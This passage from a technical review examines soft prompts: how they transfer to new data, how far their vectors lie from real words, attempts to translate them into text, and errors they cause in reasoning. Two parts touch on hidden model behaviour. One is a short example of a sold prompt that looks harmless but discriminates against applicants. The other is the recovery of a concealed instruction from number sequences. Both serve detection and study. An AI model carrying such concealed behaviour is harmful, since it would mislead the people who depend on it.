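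Results varied by test set. Almost no model lost accuracy on a new set of questions from Wikipedia, which suggests that switching datasets does not always change the data much. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, using a prompt gave no extra robustness except in two large models. All of the study's findings are limited by its use of SQuAD as the only training set and of a single training run for nearly every model, although six runs of one model differed little in robustness.

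### Image classes that a prompt never saw

The clearest loss to a hard prompt comes from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, a user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for every possible class. The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector w_i, and the image encoder turns the picture into a vector f. The probability of class i is

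p(i) = exp(cos(w_i, f) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_j, f) / τ)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors and τ is a constant that CLIP learned in its own training.

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with trained vectors and keeps the image and text encoders frozen. All classes share the same vectors, followed by the class name. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets. The gain was over 45 points on satellite images and 4.8 on ImageNet, a set of 1,000 everyday classes. Fine-tuning the image encoder on the same ImageNet images cut accuracy from 58.2% to 18.3%, so full fine-tuning would have been a weak baseline.

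CoOp also did well when the images changed but the classes stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet and tested them on four variants of it: newly collected photos, sketches, photos chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong, and renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The table gives percentage accuracy for the most accurate of the four image encoders they tried.

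| Prompt | ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Hard photos | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 74.0 |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 71.9 | 64.2 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 74.3 |
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 71.7 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 49.9 | 75.1 |

Testing four image encoders on four variants gives 16 comparisons between CoOp and the hand-written prompt. CoOp scored higher in 15 of them with 4 vectors and in 11 with 16 vectors. Zhou and colleagues think the shorter prompt is more robust because it has fewer parameters to overfit with.

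Two details weaken the result. CoOp's lead over the hand-written prompt shrinks from 5.0 points on ImageNet to 1.2 points on renditions, so accuracy improved on every dataset while the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures widened. The comparison also used only one hand-written prompt. Averaging over many hand-written wordings raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 68.7%, but Zhou and colleagues report this only for ImageNet. A gain of the same size on the sketches would have eliminated CoOp's lead there.

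The following year the same four researchers found a much more serious weakness, which they describe in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. CoOp's low accuracy on classes left out of training looks worse next to its accuracy on the trained classes and the scores of the hand-written prompts. These are averages over the 11 datasets, in per cent:

| Prompt | Trained classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
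|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 |

The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b), which penalises a large difference between them. By that measure, CoOp did no better than the hand-written prompt, because its loss of 11 points on unseen classes offset its gain of 13 on trained ones. CoOp scored below the hand-written prompt on the unseen classes of all 11 datasets, by margins ranging from 0.3 points on ImageNet to 21 on a dataset of human actions.

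On one dataset of scene photographs, CoOp learned vectors that help to tell classes such as "arrival gate" and "cathedral" apart, but the same vectors worked badly for "wind farm". The training loss covers only the trained class names, so it does not stop the vectors from distorting how the text encoder represents other class names.

The comparison somewhat favours the hand-written prompts, because CLIP's developers had refined the wording for each dataset using all of its classes, including those left out of CoOp's training. That cannot be the main reason for the gap, however. CoOp's vectors started as the embeddings of "a photo of a", and for some datasets, such as the one of car models, the hand-written prompt was just that phrase followed by the class name. On the car classes left out of training, accuracy was 74.9% with the hand-written prompt, which was in effect CoOp's starting point,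 and 60.4% after training.

CoCoOp was the researchers' reply. It adds a small two-layer network that reads the features of the image x and outputs one vector, π(x). CoCoOp adds π(x) to every prompt vector:

v_m(x) = v_m + π(x)

CoCoOp's prompt therefore changes with each image, and the researchers argue that this shifts its focus from a fixed set of classes to the individual image. Compared with CoOp, CoCoOp raised accuracy on unseen classes by 8.5 points and lowered it by 2.2 points on the trained classes. The extra parameters do not explain the gain. On ImageNet, lengthening CoOp's prompt from 4 to 60 vectors gave it nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp, but its accuracy on unseen classes fell from 67.9% to 65.3%. CoCoOp reached 70.4%.

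CoCoOp still scored below the hand-written prompts on the unseen classes in 7 of the 11 datasets. It is also slow, because the text encoder has to process a new prompt for every class for each image.

In practice, a classifier often has to choose among old and new classes together. The researchers tested this by training on half the classes and then offering all of them as answers. Hand-written prompts reached 65.2% accuracy, CoOp 65.6% and CoCoOp 69.1%. CoOp's gain of less than half a point over hand-written prompts hardly justified collecting training images in this case.

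In a harsher test, the researchers trained prompts on all of ImageNet and tested them on the ten other datasets. CoCoOp averaged 65.7% accuracy and CoOp 63.9%. The researchers compared only learned prompts, so the result does not show whether either was better than a plain hand-written phrase.

CoOp and CoCoOp again beat the hand-written prompt on a benchmark where the context around the object changes but the classes stay the same. With the same image encoder as in the ImageNet tests, hand-written prompts averaged 67.2%, CoOp 73.3% and CoCoOp 72.7%. So with CLIP, learned prompts did better than hand-written ones when the images changed, but worse when the classes changed.

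This may not carry over fully to language models. In CLIP, the text encoder processes the trained vectors with a class name, separately from the image, whereas a language model processes the soft prompt and the user's input in one sequence. Later methods such as KgCoOp modify CoOp's training to improve results on unseen classes, according to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025).

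### Soft prompts distilled from reinforcement-learning experts

The most recent comparison involves much more capable models. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model in one domain at a time, such as mathematics or coding, where a program can check the answers. They then have to combine the resulting expert models. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (November 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead store each expert in a soft prompt.

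The procedure uses a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The expert answers questions from its domain, and a checking program discards the wrong answers. Prompt tuning on the remaining answers produces a soft prompt of 256 vectors. The user combines experts by placing their prompts one after another.

Half of the training examples have 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, because the prompt has to work next to other prompts. In an earlier version of the set-up, adding this text raised the combined prompts' average score in the experts' own domains from 64.5 to 66.6.

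The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and experts in mathematics, coding, science and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared the four combined prompts, 1,024 vectors in all, with three ways of putting the experts' skills into the weights:

- **TIES** merges the weight changes of the four experts directly, while trying to stop them from interfering with each other.
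- **MOPD** retrains a single model to imitate all four experts.
- **Merged LoRA** trains one LoRA adapter per expert on the same answers as the soft prompts, then adds half of each adapter's changes to the model.

On benchmarks from the four training domains, the soft prompts averaged 67.8, MOPD 67.8, TIES 67.5 and merged LoRA 65.5. The model with no prompt averaged 50.4. Since the first three are so close, their scores on other tasks are a fairly clean comparison of transfer. Zhang and colleagues used six benchmarks from outside the training domains:

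| Benchmark | No prompt | Soft prompts | TIES | MOPD | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (refusing only unsafe requests) | 80.4 | 88.2 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.1 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 64.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 47.6 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 47.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 31.5 | 33.5 | 33.6 | 31.9 | 32.7 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning) | 11.1 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 23.0 |
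| FinQA (financial reasoning) | 66.3 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| Mean | 50.3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 53.8 |

The soft prompts had the highest mean score, and they scored below the unprompted model only on TruthfulQA, by 0.4 points. A thousand active vectors did little damage to performance on tasks they were not trained on. But in the small transformers that Petrov and colleagues trained, a prefix for one task nearly destroyed performance on the others.

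The soft prompts' lead over the other methods is narrower than the means suggest. XSTest and BFCL account for about 85% of their lead over TIES. On the other four benchmarks, the soft prompts average 49.0 and TIES 48.5. The table also omits the stronger LoRA variant, because merging the adapters with TIES had worked slightly better in the training domains.

Much of the improvement over the unprompted model seems to come from what the experts had learned. Accuracy on BBEH more than doubled with every method, whether it stored the new skill in a prompt or in the weights. Any method that teaches careful reasoning will score higher on a benchmark that requires it, so these gains are weak evidence about how soft prompts behave on input unrelated to their training. TriviaQA is perhaps the closest of the six to that case, and the soft prompts gained 2 points on it.

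A more direct test of transfer used one expert at a time. The instruction-following expert scored 52.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, compared with 58.6 for the model it came from, so reinforcement learning in one domain had reduced performance in another. The soft prompt distilled from the same expert scored 62.6. However, the prompt and the expert differ in training method as well as in where they store the skill, since the prompt learned from checked answers and the expert learned by reinforcement learning. A single LoRA adapter trained on the same answers would help separate these two factors, but Zhang and colleagues report LoRA results in this experiment only after merging.

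The prompts sometimes interfered with each other. The score on instructions was 66.7 with the instruction prompt alone and 64.6 with the science and coding prompts added, and the coding prompt contributed to the drop. Removing the mathematics prompt from the full set raised the coding score by 1.9 points but lowered the science score by 6.5.

The six-benchmark comparison does not include a hand-written prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues compared written instructions with a soft prompt for imitating a mathematics expert based on a 20-billion-parameter model. They measured how much each closed the gap between the frozen model's next-token probabilities and the expert's. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap, while instructions to question and check each step closed at most 2.1%. This experiment does not test whether a sensible written instruction would raise the unprompted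 mean of 50.3 on the six other benchmarks.

The evidence comes from one model and four domains. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a frozen model may still behave unsafely once a prompt is attached, and that XSTest covers only refusals.

### Direction and cause

A transfer benchmark can show which of two methods trained on dataset A does better on dataset B. Even this result holds only for that pair of datasets, in that order. Prompt tuning had a clear advantage when trained on Quora questions and tested on news sentences, but almost none in the reverse direction.

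When a soft prompt scores lower on a second dataset, the cause is hard to find because two datasets usually differ in many ways at once. For eleven text classification tasks, Waldis and Gurevych (2023), in *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, estimated how far the test data differed from the training data in subject matter, readability, length and the mix of labels. They trained all the weights of several models rather than soft prompts, but the problem they found applies to any transfer benchmark.

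Three of the tasks are domain shifts. The table shows F1 for a fully fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google. The last two columns show how much the test texts differed from the training texts in average word count and in the mix of labels, where 0 means an identical mix.

| Task | ID score | OOD score | Length difference | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 90.4 | 89.3 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
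| Entailment | 93.6 | 50.7 | 31.2 | 12.8 |
| Stance (for or against) | 61.1 | 31.1 | 60.8 | 70.8 |

A benchmark that reported only the scores would describe all three tests as a change of domain, yet the model lost about 1 point on reviews, 30 on stance and 43 on entailment. Text length does not explain the gap between reviews and stance, since both differ from their training data by the same amount. Changes in the mix of labels may explain part of it. Waldis and Gurevych found that ChatGPT, when prompted, did worse than the fine-tuned models on average but better where the label mix had changed a lot. But the label mix changed much less for entailment than for stance, and the entailment score fell further, so labels cannot be the full explanation.

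The same uncertainty applies to the 12.5 points that prompt tuning gained over full fine-tuning on TextbookQA. Textbook questions differ from SQuAD in subject, and may also differ in phrasing, passage length and answer format. Lester and colleagues did not vary these separately, so their result doesn't show which difference hurt full fine-tuning.

The methods also differ in several ways at once. Compared with full fine-tuning, prompt tuning freezes the weights, trains far fewer parameters and uses a different learning rate. The number of parameters had no consistent effect in the experiments above. On WebNLG, adapters with 3% of the model's parameters did better on unseen topics than adapters with 0.1%, but in CLIP, adding vectors to CoOp's prompt made it worse on unseen classes. There is somewhat better evidence that freezing the weights helps, because prefix-tuning and adapters both beat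 full fine-tuning on unseen WebNLG topics. But the larger question-answering study included the same two kinds of method and found no such advantage.

Comparisons with a hard prompt can also mislead because, as Waldis and Gurevych point out, a large model's original training data may have included the test data. The untrained baseline can then score well on supposedly unfamiliar data. Testing on material written after the model's training ended would remove this problem. Changing only one property of the test set at a time, such as the label mix or the wording of the questions, would make it easier to identify the cause of a drop in score.

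## Where learned prompt vectors lie and whether models can read them

Transfer benchmarks rarely show why a soft prompt loses accuracy on new data, but one possible cause is the prompt vectors themselves. The frozen model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, while a soft prompt can take any value between them. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) argues that, without training on this in-between space, the model's responses there may change abruptly. A prompt could then fit its training examples through some quirk of the model and fail on other inputs.

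Researchers have measured how far trained prompt vectors lie from the embeddings of real words and have tried to interpret these vectors. Almost none of these studies measured accuracy on out-of-distribution data, so the claim that unusual vectors are less robust is mostly an inference.

### The nearest words can spell anything

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding matches it best. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the resulting text may have nothing to do with what the prompt does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) on five classification tasks, forcing each prompt to stay close to a text they had picked. The 62 texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages, one of which was a line of computer code.

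To keep the vectors near the chosen text, they added a term to the usual loss:

new loss = next-token loss + γ × distance

The distance term is the squared distance between each vector and the embedding of the chosen token at that position, averaged over the length of the prompt. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a very large γ turns the vectors into the chosen text and makes accuracy poor. Khashabi and colleagues found that a γ of 0.01 was a reasonable compromise on every task. Both the penalised and the unpenalised prompts started from the embeddings of the chosen text, so comparing them isolates the effect of the penalty.

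| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy near irrelevant text | Word overlap with that text | Relative drop | Relative drop near a true task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
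| Question types | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

When the overlap was 94%, usually only one word differed. Prompts that read as irrelevant text lost about 1.4% of their accuracy on average, and prompts that read as a correct description of the task lost 1.6%, so being close to the right words gave no advantage.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share any given token as their nearest word, and that the model's many layers can turn small differences between these vectors into very different behaviour. In line with this, the penalty reduced performance on two-class film reviews by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Prompts of only four tokens were harder to match to the chosen text, and their overlap with it stayed below 60%.

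A learned prompt's nearest words may not reveal what it does, which creates a security risk. For example, a company could sell a prompt for ranking job applicants whose nearest words look harmless but whose vectors discriminate against a minority group.

A soft prompt can fit its task well while lying close to the vectors of ordinary words. It is unknown whether such prompts work better on data from other sources, because the study used only test data from the same source as the training data.

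### How far the vectors lie from real words

Ordinary training has no such penalty, and the soft prompts it produces tend to lie elsewhere. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space distinct from those of natural language. They warn that reading soft prompts as text may therefore mislead.

*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) reports on a related case, the vectors that a speech adapter (a small network) produces from recorded speech and feeds into a language model. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Real tokens had a median cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 to their nearest other token, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for the adapter's vectors. Length separated the two less reliably. The adapter's vectors were about as long as token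 embeddings in the Gemma models, but nearly 13 times as long in a small Qwen model.

Prompts trained for a task can be just as far from the token embeddings. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a four-vector prompt that made Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, answer concisely. The tokens nearest to its vectors were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with similarities of around 0.09. A random direction's best match would also score about 0.09 if the embeddings of the model's roughly 262,000 tokens pointed in independent random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions.

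### Learned vectors in another model

If a learned vector worked like a new word, it might also work in other models. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a text-to-image generator, an object detector and an image classifier, all of which process their instructions with a text encoder. The researchers trained 4,800 vectors for 40 visual concepts, such as a particular sneaker or a sombrero.

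Each embedding started at an ordinary word, the anchor, and could move only a limited distance from it. They measured this distance as a fraction δ of the gap between the anchor and its closest neighbouring word:

‖v − anchor‖ / (distance from the anchor to the nearest other word) ≤ δ

Performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5, where a vector could move at most half the distance from its anchor word to any other word. The anchor was therefore still the vector's nearest word, but a vector next to "cat" could make the image generator draw a vase. Irrelevant anchors worked as well as relevant ones.

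To move an embedding to another model, Trabucco and colleagues used a linear map, fitted by least squares on more than 40,000 words in both models' vocabularies. Ordinary words worked almost as well after the move, even when the researchers had left them out of the fitting. Random points close to ordinary words gave similar results, but the trained embeddings lost much of their performance.

The researchers argue that training finds a small shift ε away from the anchor word w that exploits the details of one model. Because the map is linear, T(w + ε) = T(w) + T(ε), so the second model receives its own version of the anchor word plus a shift that has no special effect on it. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the result as snapping back to the nearest shared word and losing the fine detail of the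 training.

Trabucco and colleagues compare these shifts to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that flip a model's answer. They also examined the image generator's text encoder, using an embedding anchored at "strawberry" and trained to mean "sombrero". The early layers still represented a strawberry, and only the last layers represented a sombrero.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a milder result for a model that reads images and text together. The study trained one to three vectors for Qwen3-VL-8B to detect objects in specialised pictures, such as medical scans. In that model, the vectors scored 2.9 points higher than a hand-written prompt. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they raised its detection score by 0.8 points, a small gain given that scores varied by 20–28% between training runs.

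A vector that fails in a second model depends on the details of the first, but it may still work on unfamiliar inputs in the first model. In the embedding study, the vectors worked well in their own model on pictures that were not used in training.

### Putting the vectors in a sentence

A model can sometimes describe a soft prompt better than its nearest words do. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tests this by asking Gemma 3 4B to explain a soft prompt trained to reproduce the model's own behaviour under a known instruction, such as "Be concise.", so the correct answer is known. The ordinary soft prompt, placed before the user's message, closed 97% of the gap between the model's usual output probabilities and those under the instruction, but when asked to explain the prompt, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite."

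The remedy was to train the vectors inside a short sentence. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a summary of the same project, gives the example "Please §.", where § marks their place. Training switched at random between several frames, including "Be §." and "You should §.", so that the vectors would not depend on any one of them. The framed prompt closed 99% of the gap, and the model now described it as "Be concise." The model described a framed prompt for answering in Spanish as "Please respond in Spanish."

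The project also examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a layer's activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept such as brevity. The table shows how many of the features that the target behaviour activates in a middle layer are also active with the soft prompt. The third target was a literary style produced by adding a vector to the model's activations, without a text instruction.

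| Target | Features active for the target | Shared by ordinary soft prompt | Shared by framed soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answer in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary style | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The sparse autoencoder also reconstructed the ordinary "concise" prompt's activity with about 50 times the error it had for random tokens. This suggests that the prompt put the model into a state that normal text does not produce. Framing brought the error close to normal.

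Framing helped, but the framed "concise" prompt still shared only 7% of the instruction's features. The ordinary prompt shared 1% of them yet changed the model's behaviour almost exactly as intended, so the model evidently does not need recognisable features to follow a soft prompt. For the literary style, framing made the fit worse, closing 66% of the gap instead of 76%. The experiments cover a few simple behaviours in one small model and include no out-of-distribution test.

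### Translating soft prompts into text

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into written instructions. They first trained a soft prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of several hundred language tasks. Then they used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the model to output a task's written description when given its soft prompt.

When the translations were used as ordinary prompts on tasks the translator had not seen, the answers scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L, compared with about 0.7 for the soft prompts themselves. The translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average, while InSPEcT, an earlier method that needs no trained translator, kept 13%. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task.

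The 32% probably understates how well the translator reads the vectors. The original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the tasks used to train the translator, and a quarter of the translations did at least as well as the originals. Much of the loss seems to come from using a short written instruction at all. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator learned to state what a task is but not how to solve it, because its training texts only stated tasks.

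The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model not used in the training, with no loss of performance. The InSPEcT descriptions, which were often garbled, performed worse than the generic prompt on that model.

Other researchers ask the model itself to put a soft prompt into words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone. Their method, SALVE, trains a soft prompt on the sequences and asks the same model to describe it. SALVE builds the description sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that best predict the sequences. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered text named the right animal.

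These soft prompts had no sentence frame, but they took the place of the system prompt, where a chat model normally receives standing instructions. Models may therefore be able to read ordinary soft prompts better than the Gemma experiments suggest, if the prompts are in the right position and the model makes many attempts to describe them.

### From strange vectors to fragile prompts

One result reported earlier counts against a simple link between how far prompt vectors lie from ordinary words and how poorly they perform outside their training data. CoOp's vectors started as the embeddings of "a photo of a", but the learned vectors were much less accurate than that phrase on car models left out of training, so starting from ordinary words did not keep them robust.

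Zhang and colleagues learned a soft prompt for imitating a mathematics expert that written instructions could barely match. It worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Other prompts made by the same method transferred well beyond their training domains, so being hard to put into words does not seem to prevent good transfer.

The suspected cause of the lost robustness is that prompt vectors draw too much attention on unfamiliar text, which a vector can do whether or not it resembles a word.

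Hu and colleagues' experiment on text prompts offers some evidence on the other side. They compared SALVE with several methods that search directly for a text prompt. Some of these methods found gibberish that predicted the number sequences almost as well as readable prompts. The researchers then asked the model about its favourite animal, a question unlike anything in the training data.

| Prompt | Loss on number sequences (lower is better) | Names the target animal as favourite |
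|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 4% |
| Gibberish from GBDA, a gradient-based search | 0.452 | 9% |
| Readable text from LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.445 | 80% |
| Readable text from SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
| The original hidden instruction | 0.410 | 98% |

GBDA and LARGO fitted the numbers about equally well, but only LARGO's readable text carried the instruction over to a new kind of question. This supports the idea that unnatural prompts generalise worse. However, the test favours readable prompts because the instruction to be recovered was itself readable. It also compares only text prompts, so it can't show whether the soft prompts behind the readable versions would have carried over.

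A direct test of whether distance from words causes fragility would repeat the experiment of Khashabi and colleagues with several values of γ and score every prompt on OOD data. If distance does cause fragility, then among prompts with equal in-distribution accuracy, those kept closer to words should lose less accuracy on OOD data. None of the studies above ran this comparison.

### Optimised text prompts overfit too

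*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts made of ordinary text also lose robustness outside their training data, so continuous vectors cannot be the only cause. It studies programs in which a language model improves a written prompt over many rounds, each time reading wrong answers, criticising the prompt and rewriting it. Prompts produced this way tend to grow longer and collect rules that help with only a few examples. In a task about counting objects, such a rule might be to count tomatoes as vegetables, whereas a broader rule would be to list every item before counting.

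Fu and colleagues define the generalisation gap of a prompt p as its loss on a new distribution minus its loss on the training data:

Δ(p) = L_new(p) − L_train(p)

Prompt distributional overfitting occurs when optimisation lowers the training loss but widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. This definition is loose because it includes some prompts that improved on both. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% on the training data and from 50% to 45% on new data, the gap grows from 30 to 35 points. Comparing the prompt's accuracy on new data with the original prompt's is a better way to tell whether optimisation did harm.

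They trace the problem to what they call representational inefficiency:

I(p) = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

Scope runs from 0 to 1 and is the average relevance of a rule across the inputs of a task. In an invented example, a prompt of 100 tokens with an average scope of 0.9 scores 10, and one of 350 tokens with a scope of 0.4 scores 210. Ideally, optimisation would minimise the training loss plus a multiple of I(p), as in ordinary regularisation. No one can calculate the scope of a rule exactly, so TextReg approximates this goal in three steps:

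1. A language model sorts each proposed correction into general rule, patch for one example, or matter of style, and discards the last two. It favours rules that have come up in earlier rounds.
2. After each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt grew by more than 20%, and a language model judges whether its rules became narrower. If either happened, the program writes an instruction to shorten or generalise.
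3. The next rewrite follows both the corrections and this instruction, with the corrections taking priority.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also optimised prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on two other such sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four small open models. The fixed prompt is an instruction to think step by step, and TextGrad and REVOLVE are earlier optimisation methods.

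| Test | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Tracking 5 swapped objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Tracking 7 swapped objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith (mathematics) | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

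TextGrad and REVOLVE both did worse than the fixed prompt on four of the six tests, so optimising a text prompt can make it worse. TextReg beat the fixed prompt clearly on tracking and slightly on ordering, and tied with it on mathematics. On the three-object puzzles used for training, TextReg's accuracy was about two points lower than TextGrad's.

Prompt length is only part of the explanation. On the seven-object puzzles, with two of the four models, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens and reached 47.0%. REVOLVE's prompts were shorter, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%. TextGrad with a plain length penalty also did worse than TextReg on all four puzzle tests.

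Fu and colleagues optimised the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B but ran the OOD tests on four other models, so some of the loss may come from the change of model. When they used Llama-3-8B for both optimisation and testing, TextReg's lead over TextGrad on tracking seven objects was 3.2 points, compared with 10.3 in the main experiment.

Text prompts can therefore also overfit to the training distribution, but a person can find the rule about tomatoes and delete it. With an overfitted soft prompt, they would first need a reliable translation of the vectors into text, and even then could not edit the vectors by hand.

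## Errors in generated answers when a soft prompt is active

The damage from a soft prompt is easiest to see in the model's answers, but average scores can hide it. If a soft prompt raises accuracy from 64.9% to 65.5%, it may have corrected six answers in every thousand and spoiled none, or corrected 106 and spoiled 100. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's answers to each question with and without the soft prompt.

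Published tests have found several kinds of error. The model may reason wrongly on questions it can solve without the soft prompt, do far worse on problems harder than those the prompt was trained on, consistently favour one answer, ignore instructions, or give answers in an unusable form.

### Questions the model could already solve

Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracies above in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, using the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, before and after adding a soft prompt of 100 vectors to Llama3-8B. They give an example of a GSM8K problem that the model solves on its own. With the soft prompt, it makes mistakes in the intermediate steps and reaches a wrong answer. They had trained the soft prompt on GSM8K itself, so a soft prompt can cause wrong answers even without a change of domain.

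To find out what goes wrong, they measured how strongly the soft prompt influences each later token. Attention weights alone are a poor guide, because a token can attend heavily to a vector that barely affects the result. They used a saliency score instead, which they calculated for each layer and each pair of positions:

S = | sum over heads of A × ∂L/∂A |

Here A is the attention weight between the two positions, and ∂L/∂A is the rate at which the loss L changes with that weight. In an invented example, a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.004, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.05. The second connection scores about twelve times as high, although its attention weight is a quarter as large.

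The soft prompt's influence on the question and the reasoning peaked between layers 2 and 10. On some questions a single vector dominated, which Fan and colleagues call accumulation. They count it when one vector has more than ten times the average influence, which is over a tenth of the total when there are 100 vectors.

In a random sample of 100 examples, Fan and colleagues found that accumulation in the early layers often came with a change in the last layer, where the second half of the model's reasoning relied heavily on the soft prompt. When they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, this late influence was stronger on average in the wrong ones. In correct answers, the later steps relied more on the question and the earlier steps. Their explanation is that a soft prompt gives useful hints at the start but can conflict with the reasoning if it keeps influencing the later steps.

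The link between high saliency scores and wrong answers is a correlation in a small sample. The gradient in the saliency score also tends to be larger when a model is unsure of its next token, so wrong answers might have high scores even if the soft prompt didn't cause the errors. Changing the soft prompt and checking whether the answers improve is a better test of whether it causes them.

### Masking vectors one question at a time

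Dynamic Prompt Corruption is Fan and colleagues' method for doing this. It leaves the trained soft prompt as it is for most questions and alters it only when an answer looks suspect:

1. The model answers the question with the soft prompt attached. For every token in the second half of the reasoning, the program calculates the average influence of the soft prompt in the last layer. A token counts as affected if this exceeds a limit, which by default is the average for the first half.
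2. The program divides the number of affected tokens by the number of tokens in the second half. If 45 of 60 tokens are affected, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio above a set threshold marks the answer as probably wrong.
3. For a marked answer, the program finds the vector with the most accumulation in the early layers and masks it. It also removes the smallest 10% of the numbers in the other vectors. The model then answers again.

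The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH, and on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five answer options.

| Model | Test | No soft prompt | Soft prompt | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | GSM8K | 29.5 | 38.1 | 41.9 |
| Llama2-13B | MATH | 2.0 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama2-13B | AQuA | 21.0 | 22.4 | 31.1 |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
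| Llama3-8B | MATH | 30.0 | 33.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama3-8B | AQuA | 34.0 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 37.9 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 5.1 | 15.0 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 26.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |

The ordinary soft prompt beat the untuned model in all nine rows, so the averages do not show the harm. Masking added 1.4 to 8.7 points, with an average of 3.2. The paper's abstract claims gains of 4% to 8%, but only two of the nine rows reach 4 points.

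The effect of masking depended on when it was applied and which vector was masked. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, masking the dominant vector for every question gave 65.8% accuracy, about the same as with no masking. Masking a randomly chosen vector cut accuracy to 51.3%, so the model apparently relied more on some of the other vectors than on the most influential one.

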